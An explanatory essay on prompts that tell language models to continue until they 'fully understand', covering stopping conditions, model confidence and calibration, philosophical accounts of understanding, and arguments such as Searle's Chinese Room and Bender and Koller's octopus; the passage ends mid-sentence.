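# Whether language models understand, and what it means to tell one to continue until it fully understands

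## What the instruction asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding agents, which read files, run commands and write software with little supervision. People steer them with prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language. A popular kind of prompt tells the model to hold off until it understands. For example, a user might write "ask me clarifying questions until you are 95% confident", or tell the model to keep reading some documents until it fully understands them. A user who writes this assumes that the model can understand something, can tell when it does, and will stop for that reason. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists dispute the first assumption, while the other two can be tested by experiment.

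A typical case comes from the blogger Lin, in *The Secret Weapon for Better AI Responses*. A user types "Design a workout routine for me" and gets a generic plan, then adds "Ask clarifying questions until you are 95% sure you can complete the task successfully." The model now starts by asking about the user's goals, fitness level, injuries, free days, favourite exercises and access to a gym. The second version would clearly be useful to someone with a bad knee and no gym. But Lin offers the two exchanges as illustrations and does not measure which plan served anyone better.

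The prompt is meant to prevent silent guessing. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic writes in the company's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) that when a prompt leaves something open, the model has to act on its "best guess of what I want". The user may not see that guess. In TechRadar's *Ask ChatGPT ‘What are you unsure about?’*, a reporter got a plausible itinerary for a three-day family trip from ChatGPT. It didn't mention that it knew neither the child's nap schedule nor where the family would be staying until the reporter asked what it was unsure about.

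### Where the practice comes from

The wording varies. Claude Tips' *Make Claude Interview You Before Answering* has one version that has the model ask questions until it is "confident you understand what I need", another that uses the 95% figure, and a third that caps the questions at five. The newsletter Long Live AI's *I started adding this one phrase to the end of my ChatGPT* has the model ask until its uncertainty is 0.1 or lower. Lin suggests 99% for critical tasks and 80% for brainstorming. Tips like these show that people use the instruction, but they aren't evidence that 95% works any differently from 80%.

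A better-established source is *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (2023), by White, Fu and colleagues, computer scientists at Vanderbilt University. It describes 16 reusable prompt designs, modeled on the "design patterns" that software engineers share. *Beyond AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on teaching secure programming, counts the catalog among the first of its kind and still builds on it. In one of the 16, the Flipped Interaction pattern, the model questions the user. The user states a goal, tells the model to ask questions until some condition is met, and may set how many it asks at a time. In the paper's example, ChatGPT asks about a Python application until it has "enough information" to deploy it on Amazon's cloud service, then writes the deployment script.

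White and colleagues warn that users of the pattern who already know their requirements should put them in the prompt, because otherwise the model will vary unpredictably between asking for a missing value and guessing it. They tried their prompts on ChatGPT but ran no controlled comparison of results with and without the pattern, so the catalogue is good evidence of what people were doing by early 2023 but weak evidence of how well it worked.

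Such a prompt contains a stopping condition, which tells the model when to stop asking, reading or working. AI companies now include stopping conditions in their advice to developers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* contains a sample prompt under which the model may end its turn only "when you are sure that the problem is solved". The guide also describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had told models to have "the FULL picture before replying". This had worked with older models, which needed encouragement to gather context. GPT-5 already did so readily, and on small tasks the prompt often made it search repeatedly when it could have answered from what it knew. Cursor softened the wording and found that the model made better decisions about when to search.

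By late 2026, "fully" has come to describe the outcome instead of the model's understanding. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells the model to persist until the result "fully satisfies the user's goal". Another tells it to ask questions only when the scope of the task changes significantly, something concrete blocks the work, the user has to settle a decision, or the next step is irreversible or destructive.

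### What there is to understand

In these prompts, "understand" can mean understanding a subject, such as how muscles adapt to training or how a program handles logins. It can also mean understanding the request, including what the user means but does not say. Or it can mean that the model knows enough to do the particular task.

A model can easily have one of these without the others. It may know a great deal about exercise science but not that this user wants to run a marathon. It may know that the user wants to run a marathon in October but not the user's current weekly distance, which it needs to set a sensible first week. How much information is enough depends on the task, since a few general tips require far less than a twelve-week programme for someone recovering from surgery. Further study can improve a model's grasp of a subject, but it can't reveal the condition of this user's knee.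 To learn that, the model has to ask the user a clarifying question, which fills a gap in its information or helps it choose between readings of the request. A reading is one definite interpretation of what the user wants.

Popular prompts vary in which of these objects they are about, without making the difference explicit. The Claude Tips wording is about the request. Lin's is about sufficiency, because the model must be sure that it "can complete the task". Long Live AI has the model rate the uncertainty of its response, which may be low even when the response answers the wrong question well. Cursor's "full picture" was mostly about the code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* is the most explicit. It has the model check after each search result whether it can now answer the core request with useful evidence, which is a test of sufficiency for a stated task.

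Researchers have begun to separate the objects in the prompt itself. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs a web agent to write down two numbers. The first is its uncertainty about the request, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the goal leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. The second is its confidence in the action it has just chosen. An agent could then be nearly certain that a button will book an early flight but quite uncertain that the user wanted that flight.

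It takes some care to separate confidence about what a question means from confidence in its answer. The prompt in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) lets a model answer once it is "sufficiently confident that you know the meaning of the question", and otherwise has it consider a clarifying question. A sample of written reasoning in the same paper instead expresses confidence in the answer: "I am confident that the answer is 1939".

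### State, report and rule

The *Follow-up Question Instruction*, a rule file for coding assistants, forbids any change to the code until the model has "97% confidence that you know what to build". It also requires the model to show its percentage at every exchange, and its example of a correct reply states a confidence of 92% and then asks to clarify some points. The instruction combines a supposed internal state (how sure the model is), a report of that state (the printed 92%), and a rule that uses one or the other to decide when the model should stop asking questions and start building.

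Each link can fail while the others hold. The model may have no internal state that amounts to being sure what to build. It may have such a state, but the number it prints may have little to do with it. Or the number may be accurate, but the model prints 92% and starts coding anyway, short of the 95% it was told to reach. A library guide from Thompson Rivers University suggests checking a model's grasp by asking "Do you understand?", which prompts a report but sets no rule for what the model does next. The usual 95% prompt tells the model when to stop asking questions without asking it to report its confidence, so the user sees only that the questions have ended.

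It is then hard to tell why the model stopped asking questions. A blogger at VelvetShark had Claude interview them about a small program for managing bookmarks. The interview produced a 157-line specification after 32 questions, and a fresh session built a working tool from it in about five minutes. The questions were evidently useful, but the good result doesn't show that the model reached understanding at question 32. Twenty questions might have produced the same tool, and the model might have stopped at 32 for another reason, such as the usual length of interviews in its training text.

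Karamuth (2026), in *Stop asking AI to ask you questions*, makes the point from a developer's perspective: "How does AI know when to stop asking questions? It doesn't." Karamuth claims that a model told to ask questions will do so whether or not there is anything to ask, and will stop when it runs out of questions in its memory. This explanation is wrong, because a language model has no stock of questions that could run out. Karamuth also claims that AI cannot reason, but offers no evidence. What makes a model stop asking is still a fair question, and answering it takes some knowledge of how a model produces a reply.

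### How a model comes to stop

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token it takes all the text so far, including the user's instruction, and computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations. From the last of these it derives a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

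The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A special token marks the end of the turn.

The model acquires this behaviour in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust its internal settings until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. They then adjust the settings further, in what is often called post-training, using examples of good replies and rewards for replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. After pretraining alone, the model might continue a request for a workout plan with three similar requests, whereas post-training makes it answer the request. Post-training also shapes how readily the model asks questions and when it stops, because raters and checks reward some of these habits and penalise others.

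A decision to stop asking is itself generated text. Suppose the user has answered three questions about the workout. The next reply might open with "What", leading into a fourth question, or with "Here", leading into the plan. If the model gives the first kind of opening a probability of 55% and the second 45%, two runs of the same conversation can easily differ at this point. This is one simple way that the unpredictable switching between asking and guessing that White and colleagues warned about can arise. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and this may include a sentence saying that the user has not mentioned injuries. Such a sentence makes a question about injuries more probable, but the model generates it in the same way as the rest of the text.

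Like any other part of the prompt, the characters "95%" alter the model's activations, and through them the probabilities of asking a question and of starting work. No component in the standard design holds a confidence value and compares it with 0.95. Training may have produced something that does a similar job, but reading the prompt cannot show whether a particular model has it. Ordinarily, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, "Claude stops when the work looks done." Software outside the model can impose a different stopping point. It can cap the number of questions, for example, or use a separate evaluator to check a condition after each turn, as the agent's /goal command does.

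### Confidence and how to score it

Two quantities are called a model's confidence. The first, answer probability, is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the answer it chose. In a multiple-choice test, this may be the probability of the single token "B". For a longer answer, it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. This product is a poor measure of quality for long answers. A workout plan of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of about 10⁻²³, however good the plan, because there are so many other ways to write one. Users often cannot see these probabilities. OpenAI, for example, lists the setting that returns them as unsupported in GPT-6.2.

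Stated confidence is what the model reports, in words or as a number, when someone asks how sure it is. A writer for Plus Magazine asked ChatGPT for the capital of France and how sure it was, and it replied that it was "completely certain". The model also generates this report token by token, and the report need not match the probability it gave the answer. For example, a model could give "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and then write "99%" when asked how sure it is.

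Either kind of confidence can be compared with results by measuring calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of right answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence in each and gets 70 right, the gap is 25 points. If it uses several levels of confidence, one can average the gaps at each level, weighted by the number of answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that gives 95% confidence every time scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, because every comparison is a tie.

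The two properties affect stopping quite differently. The table compares that model (A) with two other invented ones, each of which also gets 70 of 100 answers right. The last column shows the result if each model acts whenever its confidence reaches its threshold and holds back otherwise.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration gap | AUROC | Told to act only at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% on every answer | 25 points | 0.5 | Acts every time, wrongly in 30 cases |
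| B | 70% on every answer | 0 points | 0.5 | Never acts |
| C | 90% on the 70 right answers, 60% on the 30 wrong ones | 25 points | 1.0 | Never acts |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no use for deciding when to ask. Model C is as badly calibrated as A, yet with a threshold of 75% it would act in all 70 good cases and no others. The number in the prompt therefore means little until we know how a given model uses its scale.

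A 95% threshold also doesn't suit every task. If asking one more question would settle the matter at a loss of c, and a wrong result would mean a loss of L, then acting without asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × L is less than c, where p is the model's confidence. This means p must be above 1 − c/L, so a 95% threshold is right when L is twenty times c. OpenAI similarly advises that a shopping agent should check with the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before a payment than before a search.

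Scoring of this kind requires judging each case right or wrong. That is easy for the claim that Paris is the capital of France, but a workout plan has no answer key, so somebody has to decide whether "understood" means that the user liked the plan, followed it for a month or got stronger. Scoring also requires many cases. A user who gets one good plan after a stated 95% can't tell whether the model is right 95 times in 100 or only 70, because one good plan is likely either way.

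## What it is to understand, and to understand fully

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, neglected understanding for most of the modern period and returned to it near the end of the twentieth century. They write mostly about people and scientific explanations, but anyone who tells a model to continue until it "fully understands" relies on answers to two of their questions. What does a person who understands have that a person who merely knows the facts lacks? And can understanding ever be complete?

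### More than knowing the facts

A person can understand why something is so, as in the philosopher Christoph Baumberger's example, "You understand why the global mean temperature has increased". A person can also understand a whole subject, such as quantum mechanics, or what someone has just said. In each case, knowing facts falls short of understanding in a different way.

*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) repeats a standard case about understanding why, in which a child learns from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child now knows the cause but can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone who hears that the tumble dryer won't start because it is unplugged understands why at once, presumably because everyone already knows what a plug does.

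Understanding a subject involves knowing how the facts about it are connected. A person can know that it is raining and know almost nothing else about rain. But it would be odd to say that somebody understands the American Civil War if they can recite its battles and can't describe how its causes, campaigns and politics depended on one another.

Someone who doesn't fully understand an utterance has usually missed the speaker's intention. *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (Defays, 2026) describes a pragmatic kind of understanding, which consists in grasping intentions and being able to act appropriately in context. If a host asks for "nothing too heavy tonight", a cook could know the dictionary definition of every word and still make the wrong meal. The host also needs some sign that the cook has understood, which is part of what the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan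 Brennan study as common ground. Most epistemologists' accounts of understanding concern events and subjects, so they need some adjustment to apply to requests.

### The missing buttermilk

Suppose a cook knows every quantity and step of a buttermilk pancake recipe by heart and makes the pancakes well. One morning there is no buttermilk, and the cook makes toast instead, not knowing what the buttermilk does. Its acid reacts with the baking soda in the batter and releases the gas that makes the pancakes rise, so milk with a little lemon juice would work, but plain milk would give flat pancakes.

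For the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, the cook lacks a grasp of how the pieces of information fit together. The cook knows that buttermilk and baking soda go in, but not that the soda needs the acid. Stephen Grimm holds that the connections are in the world, where some things depend on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm thinks that grasping such a structure means having a "mobile" map of it. The amount of acid affects the amount of gas, which affects the height of the pancake. Someone who understands this can imagine changing one value and anticipate what happens to the others.

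Alison Hills treats the ability as central to understanding and calls it cognitive control. Her example is the belief that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. A person can accept this on someone's word with only a vague sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. Similarly, the cook might read that the pancakes rise because buttermilk is acidic, repeat it correctly, and still fail to infer that yoghurt would work. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientific understanding requires an intelligible theory. According to Kelp's summary in *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A cook with that sort of grasp can say that less acid means flatter pancakes without working out quantities.

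Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding involves compression. As Wei describes this view, someone who understands has a compact representation from which they can recover the information they need, while someone else would have a long list of disconnected facts. One sentence about acid and soda replaces a page of substitutions, and it also explains why recipes can combine plain milk with baking powder, which contains its own acid. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz give connection and compactness a similar role in their three tiers of understanding in language models.

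All of these accounts agree about the cook who makes toast, but they disagree about a second cook, who has memorised a table of fifty substitutions. This cook uses the lemon juice and makes breakfast. Judged by that morning alone, the second cook has the ability, but judged by connections or compression, he or she is no better off than the first. The difference shows only when someone asks a question that the table leaves out, such as what happens to the pancakes if the batter stands for an hour. One good answer to a "what if" question is therefore weak evidence of understanding, because a person could have memorised it.

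Kareem Khalifa thinks the abilities involved in understanding are "especially unspecial", because scientists already use them whenever they test explanations and discard the bad ones. Kelp goes further and uses two invented cases to argue against the view that understanding is an ability to manipulate representations. In one, a storyteller makes up a detailed history in which the Indian elephant descends from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the ocean. The storyteller can draw consequences from the story, correct small errors in it and extend it. Kelp argues that even if the story happened to be true, making it up would not have improved anyone's understanding of elephants. In the other, a being knows everything but can't infer or predict anything, and Kelp holds that it would still understand everything.

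The elephant case is more convincing because people do reason fluently and at length from things they have made up, whereas few have firm intuitions about an omniscient being that can't draw an inference. Kelp may be right that understanding consists in knowledge and not in ability, but other people can still judge someone's understanding only by what that person does with it.

### Close enough to an ideal

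Most theories of understanding start from the minimum that counts as understanding. Kelp thinks this is why they tend to require too much, and starts instead from maximal understanding. Every phenomenon has a full account, made up of all the truths that describe it and all the truths about its place among other phenomena. A person has maximal understanding of a phenomenon if they know its full account and their knowledge is maximally well connected.

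Kelp uses litmus paper to explain what "well connected" means here. A sample of some substance turns blue litmus paper red. Someone knows that the sample caused the change, that only acids have this effect, that the sample is an acid, and that the paper turned red because the sample is an acid. Ordinarily we'd say that this person understands the event fairly well. But suppose the person speaks four languages, learned each fact in a different one from a different informant, and hasn't yet put the facts together. Then they understand almost nothing about the event, despite knowing all four facts. When knowledge is well connected, the beliefs rest on one another in the same way that the facts support and explain one another. For example, the person believes that the sample is an acid *because* the paper turned red and only acids do that.

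On this account, the closer someone's knowledge comes to the ideal of being complete and connected, the better they understand. Kelp gives no formula for measuring that closeness and notes that nobody else has worked out degrees of understanding in detail either. So there is not yet a scale on which a person or a computer could be 95% of the way to understanding something.

People usually just say that someone understands, without mentioning degrees. According to Kelp, this is true if the person is close enough to the ideal to be likely to succeed at whatever task the context sets, given the necessary skills and decent conditions. The condition about skills means that a dyslexic student who can't show their understanding in a written exam can still count as understanding the material. How close is close enough depends on the task. In an example Kelp takes from Wilkenfeld, primary school teachers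 can truly say that someone understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee hiring a geography professor would have to deny it of the same person. Similarly, the lemon-juice principle is enough for making breakfast, but not for a bakery that wants a gluten-free version to sell at high altitude.

Other philosophers agree that context matters but describe its role differently. Felipe Morales Carbonell holds that context changes both the conditions for understanding and how well someone has to meet them. One setting might require an explanation in words, and another only the ability to make a decent pancake. Malfatti (2022) defends a richer ideal with five necessary conditions: representational accuracy, intelligibility, truth, reasonable endorsement and fitting. On either view, no one can say whether "understands" applies without specifying a setting.

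Wei turns better and worse understanding into a formal logic. Each explanation has a grade, a whole number that is higher for explanations that can support more demanding claims. Agent i understands why φ at level n, written Uᵢⁿφ, if i knows that φ and one and the same explanation, of grade n or higher, is available in every situation that i can't rule out. Level 1 stands for a minimal foothold, level 2 for everyday understanding, and some higher level for a typical scientist's. An agent's degree is the highest level reached, or infinity if there is no highest:

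degᵢ(φ) = sup({n : Uᵢⁿφ} ∪ {0})

Writing Kⱼφ for "j knows that φ", the logic defines "i understands why φ better than j" as follows:

(i ≻ j)φ if and only if Kⱼφ and degᵢ(φ) > degⱼ(φ)

Wei's example is the Earth's orbit. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around has some positive degree of understanding, a physics student has a higher one, and a researcher has a higher one still. A bystander who knows only that the Earth orbits the Sun has degree 0. Hedged explanations also get lower grades in Wei's logic. "Either lightning or arson started the forest fire" gets a lower grade than an ordinary explanation by lightning or by arson, because it doesn't say which. The levels are only ranks, so level 4 is more demanding than level 2 but isn't twice as much understanding. Wei leaves it to each application to define what makes one standard more demanding than another.

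### Whether anyone can understand fully

Taken literally, Kelp's ideal is unattainable. The full account of one pancake would include the protein in the flour, the temperature across the pan, the chemistry of browning and the pancake's relations to everything else. The psychologist Daniel Heck reaches a similar conclusion about science in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026). A cause produces its effect only together with other conditions, which have conditions of their own. Complete understanding would require Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows every variable in the system.

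Wei's logic makes the difficulty precise by defining ideal understanding as meeting every one of infinitely many finite levels. Even if someone has passed the first million levels, it is still consistent to say that someone else understands better, so no finite series of tests can establish ideal understanding. Wei also studies a version with a fixed number of levels, where an agent can reach the top one and "fully" means the top of a list that someone has drawn up.

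In an instruction, it seems sensible to read "fully understands" as relative to a list of the questions that a given job raises. Similarly, "everyone is here", said at a meeting, means that everyone on the invitation is here, and it would be absurd without an invitation list. A cook can fully understand a recipe for the purpose of making it with whatever is in the fridge. If no purpose is given or implied, "fully" adds emphasis to "understands" but doesn't set a standard that anyone could meet or fail.

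People often ask for things before they have made up their minds, so a request may be no easier to understand fully than a phenomenon, even though it involves only one person's wishes. Someone who wants a pancake recipe may never have considered whether the pancakes should keep until the afternoon. If so, they have no preference yet for the cook to understand, and a question from the cook would prompt them to form one.

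Even someone with a clear purpose can find it hard to judge how well they understand something. Kelp describes a student who learns the correct explanation of why gravitational acceleration doesn't depend on mass. Later the student hears Aristotle's rival view, that heavier things fall faster, and can't tell which to accept. Then the student learns Galileo's thought experiment, in which a heavy object is tied to a light one. On Aristotle's view, the light object should slow the heavy one, yet the pair should also fall faster than either object alone because it weighs more. The student now understands better than at the start, although the explanation hasn't changed. After hearing Aristotle's view, though, the student had learned more and was probably less confident. A student told to continue until their confidence rose would have stopped after the first explanation.

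### The feeling of understanding

Duncan Pritchard has suggested that inquiry properly ends with understanding rather than knowledge. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides will keep asking until they see how it does so. The popular prompts set much the same stopping point. But an inquirer can stop at understanding only if they can tell when they have reached it. Linda Zagzebski holds that understanding has a kind of first-person transparency, which goes with being able to give one's reasons. Wei's logic makes the stronger assumption that its agents always know which levels they have and haven't met. This assumption is convenient for the logic but unrealistic for people.

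The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that people accept explanations because they feel right, and that this feeling is a poor guide to whether the explanations are correct. Alchemists had the feeling, and so did Ptolemy, who was sure that the Earth lay at the centre of the universe. Trout traces it largely to two biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Three to six months after the trips, 84% of them showed hindsight bias, typically remembering their forecasts as better than they had been. When an outcome seems to have been obvious all along, people see no need for further explanation and stop looking for one.

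The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them give odds that their answers were right. At odds of 100 to 1, or 99% confidence, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90% of the time. Their confidence was somewhat informative, since they were more accurate when they gave more extreme odds. But if someone had told them to answer only when they were 99% sure, about a quarter of their answers would have been wrong.

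Trout suggests that the settled feeling of understanding "may be the subjective state that prompts a stopping rule". This nearly describes the prompt that tells a model to continue until it understands, though Trout wrote it two decades before chatbots could be given such a prompt. Trout also doubts that understanding matters much to good explanation. In a reply, de Regt defends the importance of understanding but agrees with Trout about the feeling, holding that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding.

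But confidence about causes of death is confidence in facts, and Trout only assumes that explanations are no different. The Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested explanations directly in 2002, beginning with 16 Yale students. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. In this and several variations, people rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to Keil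 (2003), people were greatly surprised by their own ignorance.

The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. So the cook with no buttermilk would probably answer accurately if asked "do you know how to make these pancakes?" but would be wrong about understanding how they rise. One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes. Another is that they count what they could easily look up as already known. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this worry to answers that people could get from an AI.

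Later experiments confirm the drop but complicate the explanation. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered studies online, with 240, 327 and 264 people. Participants rated their understanding of six phenomena, tried to explain one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the one they had tried to explain, as expected, but also for the other five. For example, after trying to explain how a zipper works, people claimed to know less about how snow forms. In the second and third studies, a control group copied out a passage of text instead. Their ratings fell too, though in the second study only by about half as much.

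So part of the drop comes from being asked twice. The rest can't come only from people finding specific gaps in what they know about zippers, because writing about a zipper doesn't reveal gaps in what they know about snow. Meyers and colleagues consider two possibilities: that people generalise from one failure to the rest of what they think they know, or that the illusion was ordinary overconfidence from the start. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two. The more ambitious claim that explaining a policy makes people's political views more moderate has less support. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications, with 306, 405 and 343 people, that did not reproduce the key effects.

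When people have to rely on a feeling of understanding to decide when to stop reading, the main danger is that they stop too early, especially if the subject is how something works. The feeling can also change for unrelated reasons, such as struggling with a zipper, and it may occasionally not come at all. Trout describes experiments in which people learned the details of different speakers' voices, and recognised words faster as a result, without noticing that they had learned anything about the voices. Someone who waits for the feeling in such a case will keep studying for no reason. Trying to explain the subject first is a good corrective, but how people rate their understanding afterwards doesn't show whether their explanation was right.

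Psychologists found these biases in people, and language models may not share them. But the distinction between understanding and the feeling of it applies to anything that might have either. Defays reports that the philosopher David Chalmers separates the ability to explain and use something from the experience of understanding it. A user who wants a working program needs only the abilities. If a model has no such experience, something else must make it stop. If it does, someone would have to show that the experience is a better guide in models than in people. Asking the model won't settle whether it has the experience. In February 2026 Defays asked ChatGPT whether it understood the text it generated, and it answered "No. I predict patterns based on training data." Defays gives this answer little weight because developers train such systems not to claim awareness. If a similar system says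 "I now fully understand", that deserves the same caution.

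## The view that language models do not understand

Some philosophers and linguists hold that a language model understands nothing, however good its answers are. If they are right, a model told to continue until it understands can never meet that condition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey took the opposite view, agreeing that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

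Sceptics disagree about what models lack. John Searle's objection applies to anything that merely runs a program. Others think models lack consciousness, a body, anything to lose, or a connection between words and the world. Different evidence bears on different claims, and no evidence bears on some of them.

### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program could answer that he didn't, because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and argued against it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*.

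Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside are sending him stories and questions, but his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. His answers in the two languages look equally good to the people outside, but he understands only the English stories.

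The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle claimed that a program can't produce understanding by itself, because it only specifies how to handle symbols according to their form, and the form of a symbol doesn't settle what it is about. This conclusion is narrower than people often take it to be. Searle thought that machines can understand, because he thought that human beings are machines. He attributed human understanding to the physical powers of the brain and left open whether other materials could have the same powers.

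The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything.

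The philosopher David Cole has a better version of this reply. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone else, whose beliefs come from the program. So we can't infer from Searle's ignorance of Chinese whether that other mind exists, even if he has memorised the rules and both of them share a head. The physicist Roger Penrose finds such a disembodied understanding very implausible. Cole's reply does show that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "Searle doesn't understand", but it gives no positive reason to believe the Chinese speaker exists.

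Other critics would put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols. He would match them by the rules and send out others, without knowing that they moved the robot's legs. He also points out that these critics have conceded that handling symbols isn't enough. Jerry Fodor agreed that it isn't, but replied that Searle had shown only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. Fodor thought another kind might work, but admitted that nobody knew which.

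### Whether language models refute Searle

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models refute Searle's thought experiment. Searle's rulebook pairs shapes with shapes, whereas a language model gives each word a position in a space of thousands of dimensions, in which words with related meanings lie close together. The essay illustrates this with two dimensions, lethality and speed, where a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). It concludes that the model has semantics because it uses such positions to produce its replies.

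*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the rulebook must contain a general method that works for questions nobody wrote down in advance. A Chinese speaker could ask the room to multiply any two numbers, and no finite book can list infinitely many answers.

Searle never relied on the common picture of the room as a giant phrase book, which both points rightly correct. He allowed the room "any formal program you like", so the man inside could do a language model's arithmetic with pencil and paper, multiplying the numbers for "tiger" without knowing that they had anything to do with an animal.

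A model with 100 billion internal settings does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one per second, the person in Searle's thought experiment would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. Paul and Patricia Churchland argue that our intuitions fail in cases as complex as the workings of a brain. They compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. The thought experiment asks readers to imagine what a system on that scale would or wouldn't understand, and I find that hard to do.

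Language models therefore do not change the logic of Searle's argument, but they give people more reason to distrust the intuition behind its second premise.

No behaviour could overturn Searle's argument, because he assumes from the start that the room behaves perfectly. He accepts that we would be right to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but only until we learned that it was running a program. Discoveries about a model's internal computations couldn't overturn the argument either, because they would only describe the program in more detail. A discovery about which physical processes cause understanding could, but Searle offers no test for identifying those processes.

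Suppose a user now slips a note in Chinese under the door, asking for a workout plan and adding "ask me questions until you understand what I need". The man follows his rules and sends out symbols that ask about injuries. The user mentions a bad knee, and the finished plan has no jumping in it. On Searle's view, nothing in the room ever understood the request, so the stopping condition was never met. The plan is still better than it would have been without the added sentence, because that sentence changed which symbols the rules produced. Someone who accepts Searle's argument should therefore disbelieve a model's statement "I now understand", but can still use the instruction.

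### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not just to the people who read its output. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell his example of someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more words to look up, never to a thing in the world. Symbol grounding is whatever would connect the symbols to those things. Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. He thought the problem applied only to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he proposed solving it by combining them with neural networks.

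The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this reasoning to language models in 2020. In their story, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts replying in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander asks for help in fighting off a bear, and the octopus, which has no access to anything that the words refer to, gives itself away. Their argument amounts to this:

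1. A model trained only on text has access only to the form of language, meaning which words occur with which.
2. Meaning depends on a connection between those forms and something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn that connection from the forms alone.
4. So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller use the bear to add a prediction to their argument, that a system trained on form will fail when someone needs practical help. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which is evidence against the prediction. Bender and Koller's defenders can answer that the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while chatbots have learned from people who wrote about meeting bears. That answer is fair, but it gives up the prediction, and then no behaviour counts as evidence against the argument. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers should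 settle the matter by examining whether models' internal states have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

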